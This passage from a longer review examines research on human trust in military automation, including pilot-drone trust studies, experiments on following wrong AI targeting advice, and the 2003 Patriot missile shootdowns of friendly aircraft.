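Trust was much higher in the two missions where the advice was good or started well (an average of 3.82) than in the two where it was bad or started badly (2.37). Participants also followed a larger share of the recommendations and identified more emitters correctly in the better missions. Differences between missions accounted for 58% of the variation in compliance and 54% of the variation in accuracy.

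The participants followed good advice and resisted bad advice, as calibrated users should. But their accuracy still fell when the advice was bad, so their caution did not fully protect them. They also received messages during the mission showing whether each decision had been right, and a pilot in combat may not get that feedback. Without it, they might have lost much less trust in the software after bad advice.

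Workload had less effect than Scielzo and Lin expected. In one of the two missions with hostile boats, people who reported a higher workload complied less and identified fewer emitters correctly. There was no significant relationship in the other missions, and Scielzo and Lin suspect the boats were not demanding enough.

The pilots scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58). This doesn't fit the idea that experienced aviators are more likely than novices to reject automation. But the pilots were also much older, averaging 50 against 33, so the study cannot separate the effect of flying experience from that of age.

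### First impressions

Scielzo and Lin concluded that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust, so trust stayed near its early level even after the quality of the advice changed. A new mission seemed to reset trust. If this is right, pilots may over-trust drones that start well when conditions worsen, and may keep rejecting good advice from drones that start badly.

The evidence depends on the order of good and bad advice, and Scielzo and Lin give two versions of it.

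| Mission | Order in the results | Order in the design table | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | Three bad, then two good | Low |
| 2 | All good | All good | High |
| 3 | Three good, then two bad | All bad | High |
| 4 | All bad | Two good, then three bad | Low |

If the design table is correct, participants trusted the software highly in a mission where every recommendation was wrong, even though they were repeatedly told about the errors, and trusted it little in a mission that began well. Both are hard to believe, so the version in the results is probably correct. But the finding about first impressions depends entirely on that version.

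Even then, trust may simply have followed the latest recommendation, which would also make average trust higher in mission 3 than in mission 1 because mission 3 had more good advice. A rough calculation counts against this. If each recommendation occupied a fifth of the mission, trust would have to be about 4.3 after good advice and 1.9 after bad to produce the averages of 3.82 and 2.37. Mission 2 would then average 4.3 and mission 3 about 3.3. With 28 participants, a one-point gap should have been easy to detect, but Scielzo and Lin found no significant difference between the two missions.

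So first impressions probably mattered. How long they last is unclear, because only two recommendations followed the change in each mixed mission. Lee and See report that trust takes time to respond to a fault, so these participants may still have been changing their minds when the mission ended.

Both authors work for CAE USA, a simulation and training company, which also paid for the study. Scielzo helped develop the trust scale that the paper recommends for other research. These ties are a reason to look more carefully at the claims made for the scale, but they cast little doubt on the basic result, since the gap between good and bad advice was large and in the expected direction.

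In the results, ratings on the tablet did not correlate significantly with compliance or accuracy, although the discussion says they were related to performance. A longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with both, at 0.48 for compliance and 0.41 for accuracy. But these correlations combine missions with good and bad advice, and good advice would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together even if trust had no effect on what people did.

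### Asking people and watching them

Researchers have four main ways to measure a pilot's trust, and each picks up other things as well.

| Method | What researchers record | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Ratings during or after the mission | Memory and the wording of the question |
| Behaviour | Whether the pilot accepts, checks or rejects advice, or takes back control | Workload, risk and the alternatives |
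| Gaze | How often the pilot looks at the automation | Other tasks and the cockpit layout |
| Heart rate | Changes around an event | Stress, effort and fitness |

The scale on the tablet came from an earlier study by Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. They argue that people's questionnaire answers often don't match their behaviour, partly because behaviour also depends on the risk people face, and partly because researchers usually give out questionnaires after a mission, when trust may already have changed.

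Hartzler and colleagues therefore asked for ratings during the task. Their 28 participants used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. When the software suggested a list of routes, participants could inspect a route first, reject the whole list, or accept without looking, in which case the software picked a route at random. Participants behaved in ways that indicated high trust more often when they reported high trust.

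The Army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study, by contrast, rated the automation as a whole after each trial, and their scores did not predict how much they used it. Hartzler and colleagues' participants gave their ratings minutes or seconds before deciding about a particular route. Ratings may better predict a decision when they are close to it in time and subject.

Trust ratings are awkward to collect during a real mission, so the military wants to infer trust from signals that pilots produce anyway. Algorithms that use trust estimates depend on the quality of those signals.

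### The Iowa air-combat studies

Much of this work comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. It aims to develop autonomy that pilots can trust in air combat, and it uses dogfighting as the test. The software flies the aircraft while the pilot concentrates on managing the wider battle. According to DARPA (2023), Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. In January 2023, the programme also held a trust event in simulators to prepare for flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16.

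In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) describes a method that divides the pilot's attention. The pilot manages a battle while the software handles the dogfight, and a tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. A pilot who distrusts the software is expected to keep checking the aircraft's actions and neglect the battle.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied pilots' trust in autonomy during live flight, with nine pilots and nine combat situations. They recorded how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they looked across to check on it, and how hard they were working, then compared these signals with the pilots' own trust ratings. The researchers describe the result as the first real-time measure of objective signs of trust in realistic live flight.

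The measures could not yet show whether a pilot trusted the software too much or too little, because that depends partly on how often the software makes dangerous errors, which a record of the pilot's gaze does not capture. Spending 5% of the time checking the software, for example, may be ample if it makes a dangerous error once in 500 dogfights, but reckless if it makes one in every five.

The Iowa pilots were also sitting in the aircraft they were judging, so a bad manoeuvre could hurt them, and they could feel it begin. A remote pilot with four UCAVs has less to fear from an error and fewer ways to sense one, so the same amount of checking may reflect a different level of trust.

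### What eyes and heart rate reveal

In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried to train software to recognise trust from gaze alone. They used eye-tracking data from 22 of the participants in the tornado study, taken from the 30 seconds before each trust rating. People who reported high trust kept their eyes on fewer places on the screen than those who reported low trust.

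The best version of the software classified trust as high or low with 76% accuracy. It identified every case of low trust, and 76% of the cases it labelled low were in fact low, so it must have labelled almost every case low. A program that ignored the eye-tracking data and always output "low trust" would have done about as well. The software also needed data from each person in advance, because a model trained on some people worked poorly on others.

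Heart rate has been even less informative so far. Scielzo and Lin fitted their participants with wrist sensors, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and much of the data was missing. Because of mistakes in the procedure, they had usable heart data only for pilots. On a logarithmic scale relative to each pilot's normal level, heart rate averaged −0.03 within 30 seconds of a message about a target and −0.01 at other times. The difference was statistically significant, but individual readings varied by more than ten times as much.

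A more basic problem with that comparison is that Scielzo and Lin analysed messages that confirmed the pilot's decision together with messages that contradicted it. A change in heart rate could show that the pilot was reacting to a message, but not whether trust was rising or falling. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because these reflect arousal, which has more to do with stress than with trust. They cite an earlier review that rated behavioural measures as the most suitable for military aviation.

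### Comparing trust with reliability

Pilots' behaviour also needs careful interpretation. Developers of self-driving cars count the miles between disengagements, when a person takes over, and Javorsek proposed that the Air Force count flight hours in the same way. A long interval may mean that the software is good, or that the pilot trusts it too much to intervene. The Air Force also has far less data than car developers. Javorsek cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver, while the Air Force had one or two suitable test aircraft.

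When software later flew the X-62A in dogfights, the safety pilots aboard never had to switch it off, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is a good result, but a short run without trouble proves little about rare failures. For example, 20 dogfights without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in seven.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a system that would detect the two harmful cases in the earlier model of delegation, where *p* is the machine's reliability, *q* is the pilot's reliability and *t* is the pilot's estimate of *p*. These cases are over-trust, when *t* > *q* > *p*, and under-trust, when *t* < *q* < *p*.

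Nobody has shown how to convert changes in gaze or heart rate into changes in a probability such as *t*, for example whether glancing at the autonomy twice as often means a fall from 0.95 to, say, 0.85. The system can therefore detect that a pilot's trust has changed, but not whether it has crossed *q*.

Taylor's group also built a helmet display, in virtual reality, to help pilots adjust their trust during a dogfight. It showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction of the next hard manoeuvre. Pilots found the first of these useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The software also changed its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow.

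Taylor points out that a calibration display must sometimes lower the pilot's trust, even though the people who build autonomy usually hope to raise it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system for guiding pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. Pilots using it performed better on their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. But the autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, so the experiment cannot establish whether the agents deserved the extra trust.

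DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will test several AI agents in live flight to prepare for pilots who command teams of drones. It will use modified F-16s, which DARPA photographed during autonomy tests in Florida in June 2026. A pilot's gaze will be harder to interpret with a team, because a pilot who ignores one drone for a minute may trust it completely or may be worried about another.

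## Experiments on following wrong machine advice about targets

Gaze and heart rate are indirect evidence of trust. A more direct test is to have people identify a target, give them advice that may contradict their answer, and see whether they change it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often people abandon a correct identification and how often they reject a correction.

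### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft and some of its features hidden.

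After most answers, a "team member" offered its own identification, and participants could change or keep their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that it had either completed extensive testing and training for the task or was still undergoing them. Its advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience with it. People with the least background switched after 20% of the AI's identifications. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

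The curve measures reliance, though, not automation bias. Someone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who did the opposite. The fall at the top also depends on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 background scale and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of answer changes that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which is better evidence that background helps.

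Most participants also had little to lose by switching. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. In terms of the earlier model of delegation, the person's reliability *q* was about 0.53 and the adviser's reliability *p* was 0.50. Over-trusting the adviser enough to follow it every time would have lowered their accuracy by only about three percentage points. A trained pilot who can tell a launcher from a lorry would lose far more accuracy by following the same adviser.

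### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

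The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also give predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which are higher mostly because of a different way of counting.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those in which the AI was wrong (about half) | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |

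Including rounds where the advice was right roughly halves the rate of following wrong advice, because those rounds had no wrong advice to follow. The predicted rates exclude them. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, so they don't match the second row exactly. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a pilot who wants to know what happens when a UCAV mislabels a vehicle.

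Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, almost no difference in algorithm aversion. They conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful, because they seem to have counted everyone who did not switch, including people who already agreed with the AI. The number of cadet rounds they analysed, 516, suggests this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds with advice, and only about half as many in which the AI contradicted the cadet.

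The effect on the result is large. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, so in about 200 of those rounds they had probably given the right answer already. That would account for most of the 229 "rejections", leaving only about 30 real ones. The public had scored 52% in practice, so their total probably includes many more real rejections. The cadets may have been better than the public at accepting corrections as well as at resisting errors, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this.

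It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but in the combined sample neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either, although five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The only factor that predicted it was being at West Point, which could reflect military training, the academy's selection of students or more effort.

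Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public's rate barely changed. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is ordinarily sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. A manufacturer's unjustified claims about testing might therefore mislead cadets more than civilians.

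The cadets were not serving officers, and they answered the survey for a little course credit, with nobody's life at risk. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The experiment tested errors of commission but not omission.

In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now". The headline overstates the evidence, since the study did not compare cadets before and after any training.

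### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

People deferred to the machine's advice much more often in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in this simulation chose whether a drone should fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

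Participants identified a target and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its own identification, and participants answered again before choosing to fire or withdraw. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It contradicted participants in half the rounds, regardless of who was right, and they never learned whether any answer was correct. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

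| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decision to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, students went against their original identification in 61.9% of these decisions, and the online group did so in 66.7%. The accuracy losses in the table apply only to rounds with a disagreement, so they would be about half as large over all 12 rounds.

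The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Half the students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room and half with a projection of it, with no detectable difference. Online, people changed their identifications 67.9% of the time for a talking humanoid, 68.9% for a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% for the same machine when it gave its advice in a text box. The small difference seems to come from conversation more than from a human shape. Replacing a friendly voice with plain text in a cockpit would therefore do little to prevent over-trust.

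Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But a robot that was right 72% of the time, like the students, and whose errors were independent of theirs, would disagree with them in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%, of rounds. That is about five rounds in 12, and the random robot disagreed in six, so nobody could reliably tell the two apart without feedback.

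It was not foolish to defer to the robot on the hardest pictures, either. When two equally good observers disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and people deferred mostly when they were unsure. Students who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who did not. The mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was competent. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves.

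The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people defer to machines in particular. The participants might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often.

### Officers who trust machines less

Studies of military personnel have found more reluctance to follow machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and disappeared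 when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations. A preference for human sources doesn't rule out over-trust in the machine. Suppose only 40% of a set of proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70% of the set when a human proposes it and 60% when an AI does. These officers trust the AI less than the human but still approve too many of its proposals. Researchers would need cases with a known right answer, as in the aircraft task, to distinguish caution from error.

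In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system used in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of people killed.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower for systems that caused the most civilian deaths than for those that caused the fewest. It was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones, and 0.09 lower under full autonomy than under shared control. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

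That officer's attitude is a clear case of algorithm aversion, but most of the survey's results are not, because systems that kill more civilians or are less precise deserve less trust. Trust in even the worst systems for civilians averaged 0.47, close to the middle of the scale. The survey shows that officers' trust depends on what a system does, but the officers did not have to accept or reject any advice.

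Officers' stated trust may also be a poor guide to what they will authorise. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may approve these technologies without trusting them. Likewise, some participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, agreed with a robot's suggestion but refused to give it any credit. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

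### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether people could check the answer. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was still in the picture. In the drone-strike simulation, the symbol had disappeared and participants had only a brief memory of it. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, cadets seem to have switched about 10% of the time and the comparable public about 35%, if their practice scores are a fair guide to their first answers. The random robot in the drone-strike simulation changed people's minds about 60% to 67% of the time. The groups and tasks also differed in other ways, so it is not certain that the ability to check explains the whole gap.

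People also switch more often when the task is harder, though in the aircraft task the difference between harder and easier rounds was only about three percentage points. Those who had got every practice round right switched after 18% of the AI's identifications, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

Feedback also differed between the experiments. Practice in the aircraft task showed people how good they were, which gave some of them a reason to keep their answers. The drone-strike participants had one practice round, in which the robot always agreed with them, so it made a good first impression even though its advice was random. Participants commanding simulated CCAs in Scielzo and Lin's experiment learned after each decision whether they had been right, and they followed less of the bad advice.

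High stakes alone can't explain aversion to machine advice, though they are a common explanation. Holbrook and colleagues' participants believed they were simulating life-and-death decisions, and they still gave way to the robot. They resisted more when they had identified civilians and the robot classified them as enemies than in the opposite case. This suggests that the prospect of killing makes people wary of advice to strike, whether it comes from a person or a machine. The Israeli participants' preference for human sources shows an additional wariness of machines, which was strongest where a strike would do the most harm.

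A useful experiment would have the machine advise against a strike that the officer wants to make. If officers distrust machines in general, they will tend to strike anyway. If they mainly want to avoid killing civilians because of a machine's advice, they will accept the advice. The distinction matters because rejecting machine advice can also kill civilians, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

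The effect of time pressure is the hardest to assess. The aircraft task limited how long people had for their first answer, while the drone-strike participants could think for as long as they liked, so haste does not explain why the second group deferred to the machine more. None of these experiments reproduced the situation of an operator with dozens of targets to approve. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If they are right, commanders made the decision to rely on the machine, and testing individual operators would not capture it.

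### When the pilot objects, and when the pilot cannot see

A pilot who commands several UCAVs may face any of these situations. If the sensor picture is clear, the pilot can check a label against it, as the cadets could. If the vehicle has driven behind a ridge, the pilot can only check the label against a memory of the picture. If the UCAV sends just the word "launcher", the pilot has to decide whether to trust the UCAV without seeing the target.

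The earlier example of 100 vehicles shows what would happen if a pilot deferred to the UCAV's wrong advice. Half the vehicles are hostile, the UCAV proposes strikes on 62 of the 100, and a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher. Suppose the pilot studies each picture and objects to some of the strikes, but withdraws some of these objections when the UCAV repeats its label.

| Objections withdrawn | Launchers missed | Harmless vehicles struck | Total cost |
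|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 | 45 |
| 10%, about the cadets' rate | 24 | 3 | 57 |
| 58%, the students' rate | 13 | 10 | 114 |
| All | 4 | 16 | 164 |

A pilot who gives way to the machine is right more often, because many of the pilot's objections were mistaken. If the pilot gives way as often as the students did, total errors fall from 28 to 23, but the harm from them more than doubles. An air force that judged its pilots only by accuracy would see this as an improvement.

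To protect the pilot's judgement, the UCAV could withhold its label until the pilot has classified the vehicle. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as delaying the advice to allow time for deliberation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-trust, although the task was planning healthy meals. A pilot with four aircraft to manage and a minute to decide could not classify every vehicle first, but could do so for proposed strikes. The drone-strike participants also gave their own answers first, so committing to an answer is not enough if the pilot cannot check it.

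Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human intervention is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. This applies most strongly to a pilot who sees no evidence and so cannot tell the UCAV's 46 correct proposals from its 16 wrong ones. Approving all of them gives a total penalty of 164, and refusing all of them gives 50, one for each launcher missed. With these figures, refusing is right even though the UCAV is usually correct, and it would be a mistake to call it algorithm aversion. Approving all of them would be better only if a wrongful strike were less than about three times as bad as a miss. A pilot who sees only a label can do no better than approve every proposal or refuse every one, and commanders can choose between these policies before the mission.

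## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system, operated from a van, that the US Army uses against aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Several official bodies investigated. Although Patriot is not a drone, the shootdowns are an unusually well-documented case of over-trust in an automated weapon in wartime, whereas people who follow wrong machine advice in a laboratory put nobody in danger.

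John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on the scale of autonomy), Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

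Patriot crews relied more on automation in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception. There were already warning signs. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 false detections by Patriot in that war, and cites reports that batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at targets that did not exist. It found no such firings after 23 January 1991, presumably because of fixes to the equipment and software. Hawley believes that the Army came out of the war complacent about Patriot.

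### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles while two Tornados returned to their base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

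The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery also queried the Tornado with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

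According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) says in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that they had less than ten seconds. The British figure seems more reliable because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the time in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The difference matters because a minute may be long enough to ask a neighbouring battery what it can see.

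The British summary describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile, but it does not name the operating mode. Hawley's account implies that batteries were using automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew's choice would have been whether to stop the launch.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

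On 2 April, two F/A-18s flew past Karbala in central Iraq while returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile heading towards it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

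There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and tracked the same aircraft. If that happened here, the batteries' reports had a common cause, and their agreement was no better evidence of a missile than agreement among several UCAVs with the same software fault.

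The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired an interceptor. This type of interceptor searches with its own seeker when it nears its target, and it found and hit the F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

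In The Washington Post's slightly different version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But Central Command's account fits Hawley's version better. It describes an order to go to "launch status", followed by the launch, and a breach of the procedures for obtaining that status. The account is quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC story.

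Putting the launchers on standby had in effect moved Patriot from level 6 to level 5. But the order to prepare also gave approval, so the director could approve a launch without meaning to.

### What the investigators found

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war, and Hawley's team examined how the Army had come to rely on the system as it did.

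| Cause | British inquiry (Tornado only) | Defense Science Board | Army Research Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | Covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so were too broad for Iraq | Software and displays suited heavy missile attacks, not this war | Tests had revealed misclassification, but nobody fully fixed it or told operators |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, and the battery lacked one set of codes | Encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | Identification of tracks was unreliable |
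| Isolation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Patriot, radar aircraft and warships shared too little information | Two people in a van could not see enough of the battle |
| Training | Covered general threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms | Taught operators to trust the software | Consisted of rote drills, and inexperienced people held key posts |
| Culture | React quickly, engage early and trust the system | A largely automatic way of operating | "Blind faith in technology" |

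Some of these causes had nothing to do with over-trust. One was a supply problem, since a radio was still in transit. The Tornado's IFF probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without it. The British board concluded that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the shootdown.

But these failures removed most of the crew's means of checking the computer. The remaining check, the lack of an IFF reply, was weaker than it looked because Patriot's software already counted it as one of the signs of a hostile missile. A crew who took the missing reply as confirmation were counting the same evidence twice.

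The clearest evidence for over-trust is the board's finding that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to act quickly instead.

### How a small error rate produces false alarms

The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units engaged 9 ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can make most alarms false.

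This table assumes that Patriot detects all nine missiles and varies only how often it mistakes a friendly flight for one.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,500 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 9 | 1% |

A system with the error rate in the first row would be right about 99.9% of friendly flights, and four in five of its alarms would be false. The third row matches what happened, as two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft. Ding gives 25%, or three incidents in twelve engagements, by including an F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. Counting errors per flight also overstates Patriot's error rate per decision, since the Board estimated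 that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

Nine of the ten objects that Patriot units engaged as ballistic missiles really were ballistic missiles, while the only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is very little evidence, but it illustrates why trust should be specific to a task. Crews had good reason to trust Patriot to identify ballistic missiles, but that record was little evidence that it could identify other targets correctly.

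Firing can still be the right decision when an alarm is probably false. Ding recalls that an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in 1991 after Patriot failed to intercept it. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 28 people, a mistaken shot kills a crew of two, and the interceptor always works. Firing then saves lives on average if the chance that the missile is real exceeds 2/30, or about 7%. That chance is 18% even in the first row of the table. The calculation assumes that the crew must fire at once or not at all, but a crew with a minute to spare can use some of it to check.

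The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, reacted to the F/A-18's loss by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. This would have been a serious loss, since the Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles it engaged and probably the ninth. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

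### Hawley's argument about poorly trained crews

The US military requires "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. In Hawley's experience, officials consider this requirement met if a person is at the controls. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official operating mode.

An operator who has to approve a launch is useful only if they can sometimes recognise that the system is wrong, which takes information, skill and attention. Suppose Patriot raises the 41 false alarms in the first row of the table. A crew working at level 5 who recognise nine in ten of them will fire on about four friendly aircraft, while a crew at the same level who recognise none will fire on all 41, as the machine would have done alone.

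According to Hawley, the Army had moved its crews towards the useless end of this range. After 1991 it cut their training and put less experienced people in charge of the system. Soldiers practised fixed routines until they could pass an assessment, so they had little preparation for situations the routines did not cover. Staying attentive is also hard in this job. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the study, described the work as almost a full day of boredom and then "one minute of panic".

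Hawley had warned of these causes in a 1992 paper on the risks of using Patriot's automatic mode, but could not persuade the Army to act. By Hawley's account, one of the Army's investigators later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened. It did not predict how often such accidents would occur, and Hawley accepts that the field is poor at estimating this.

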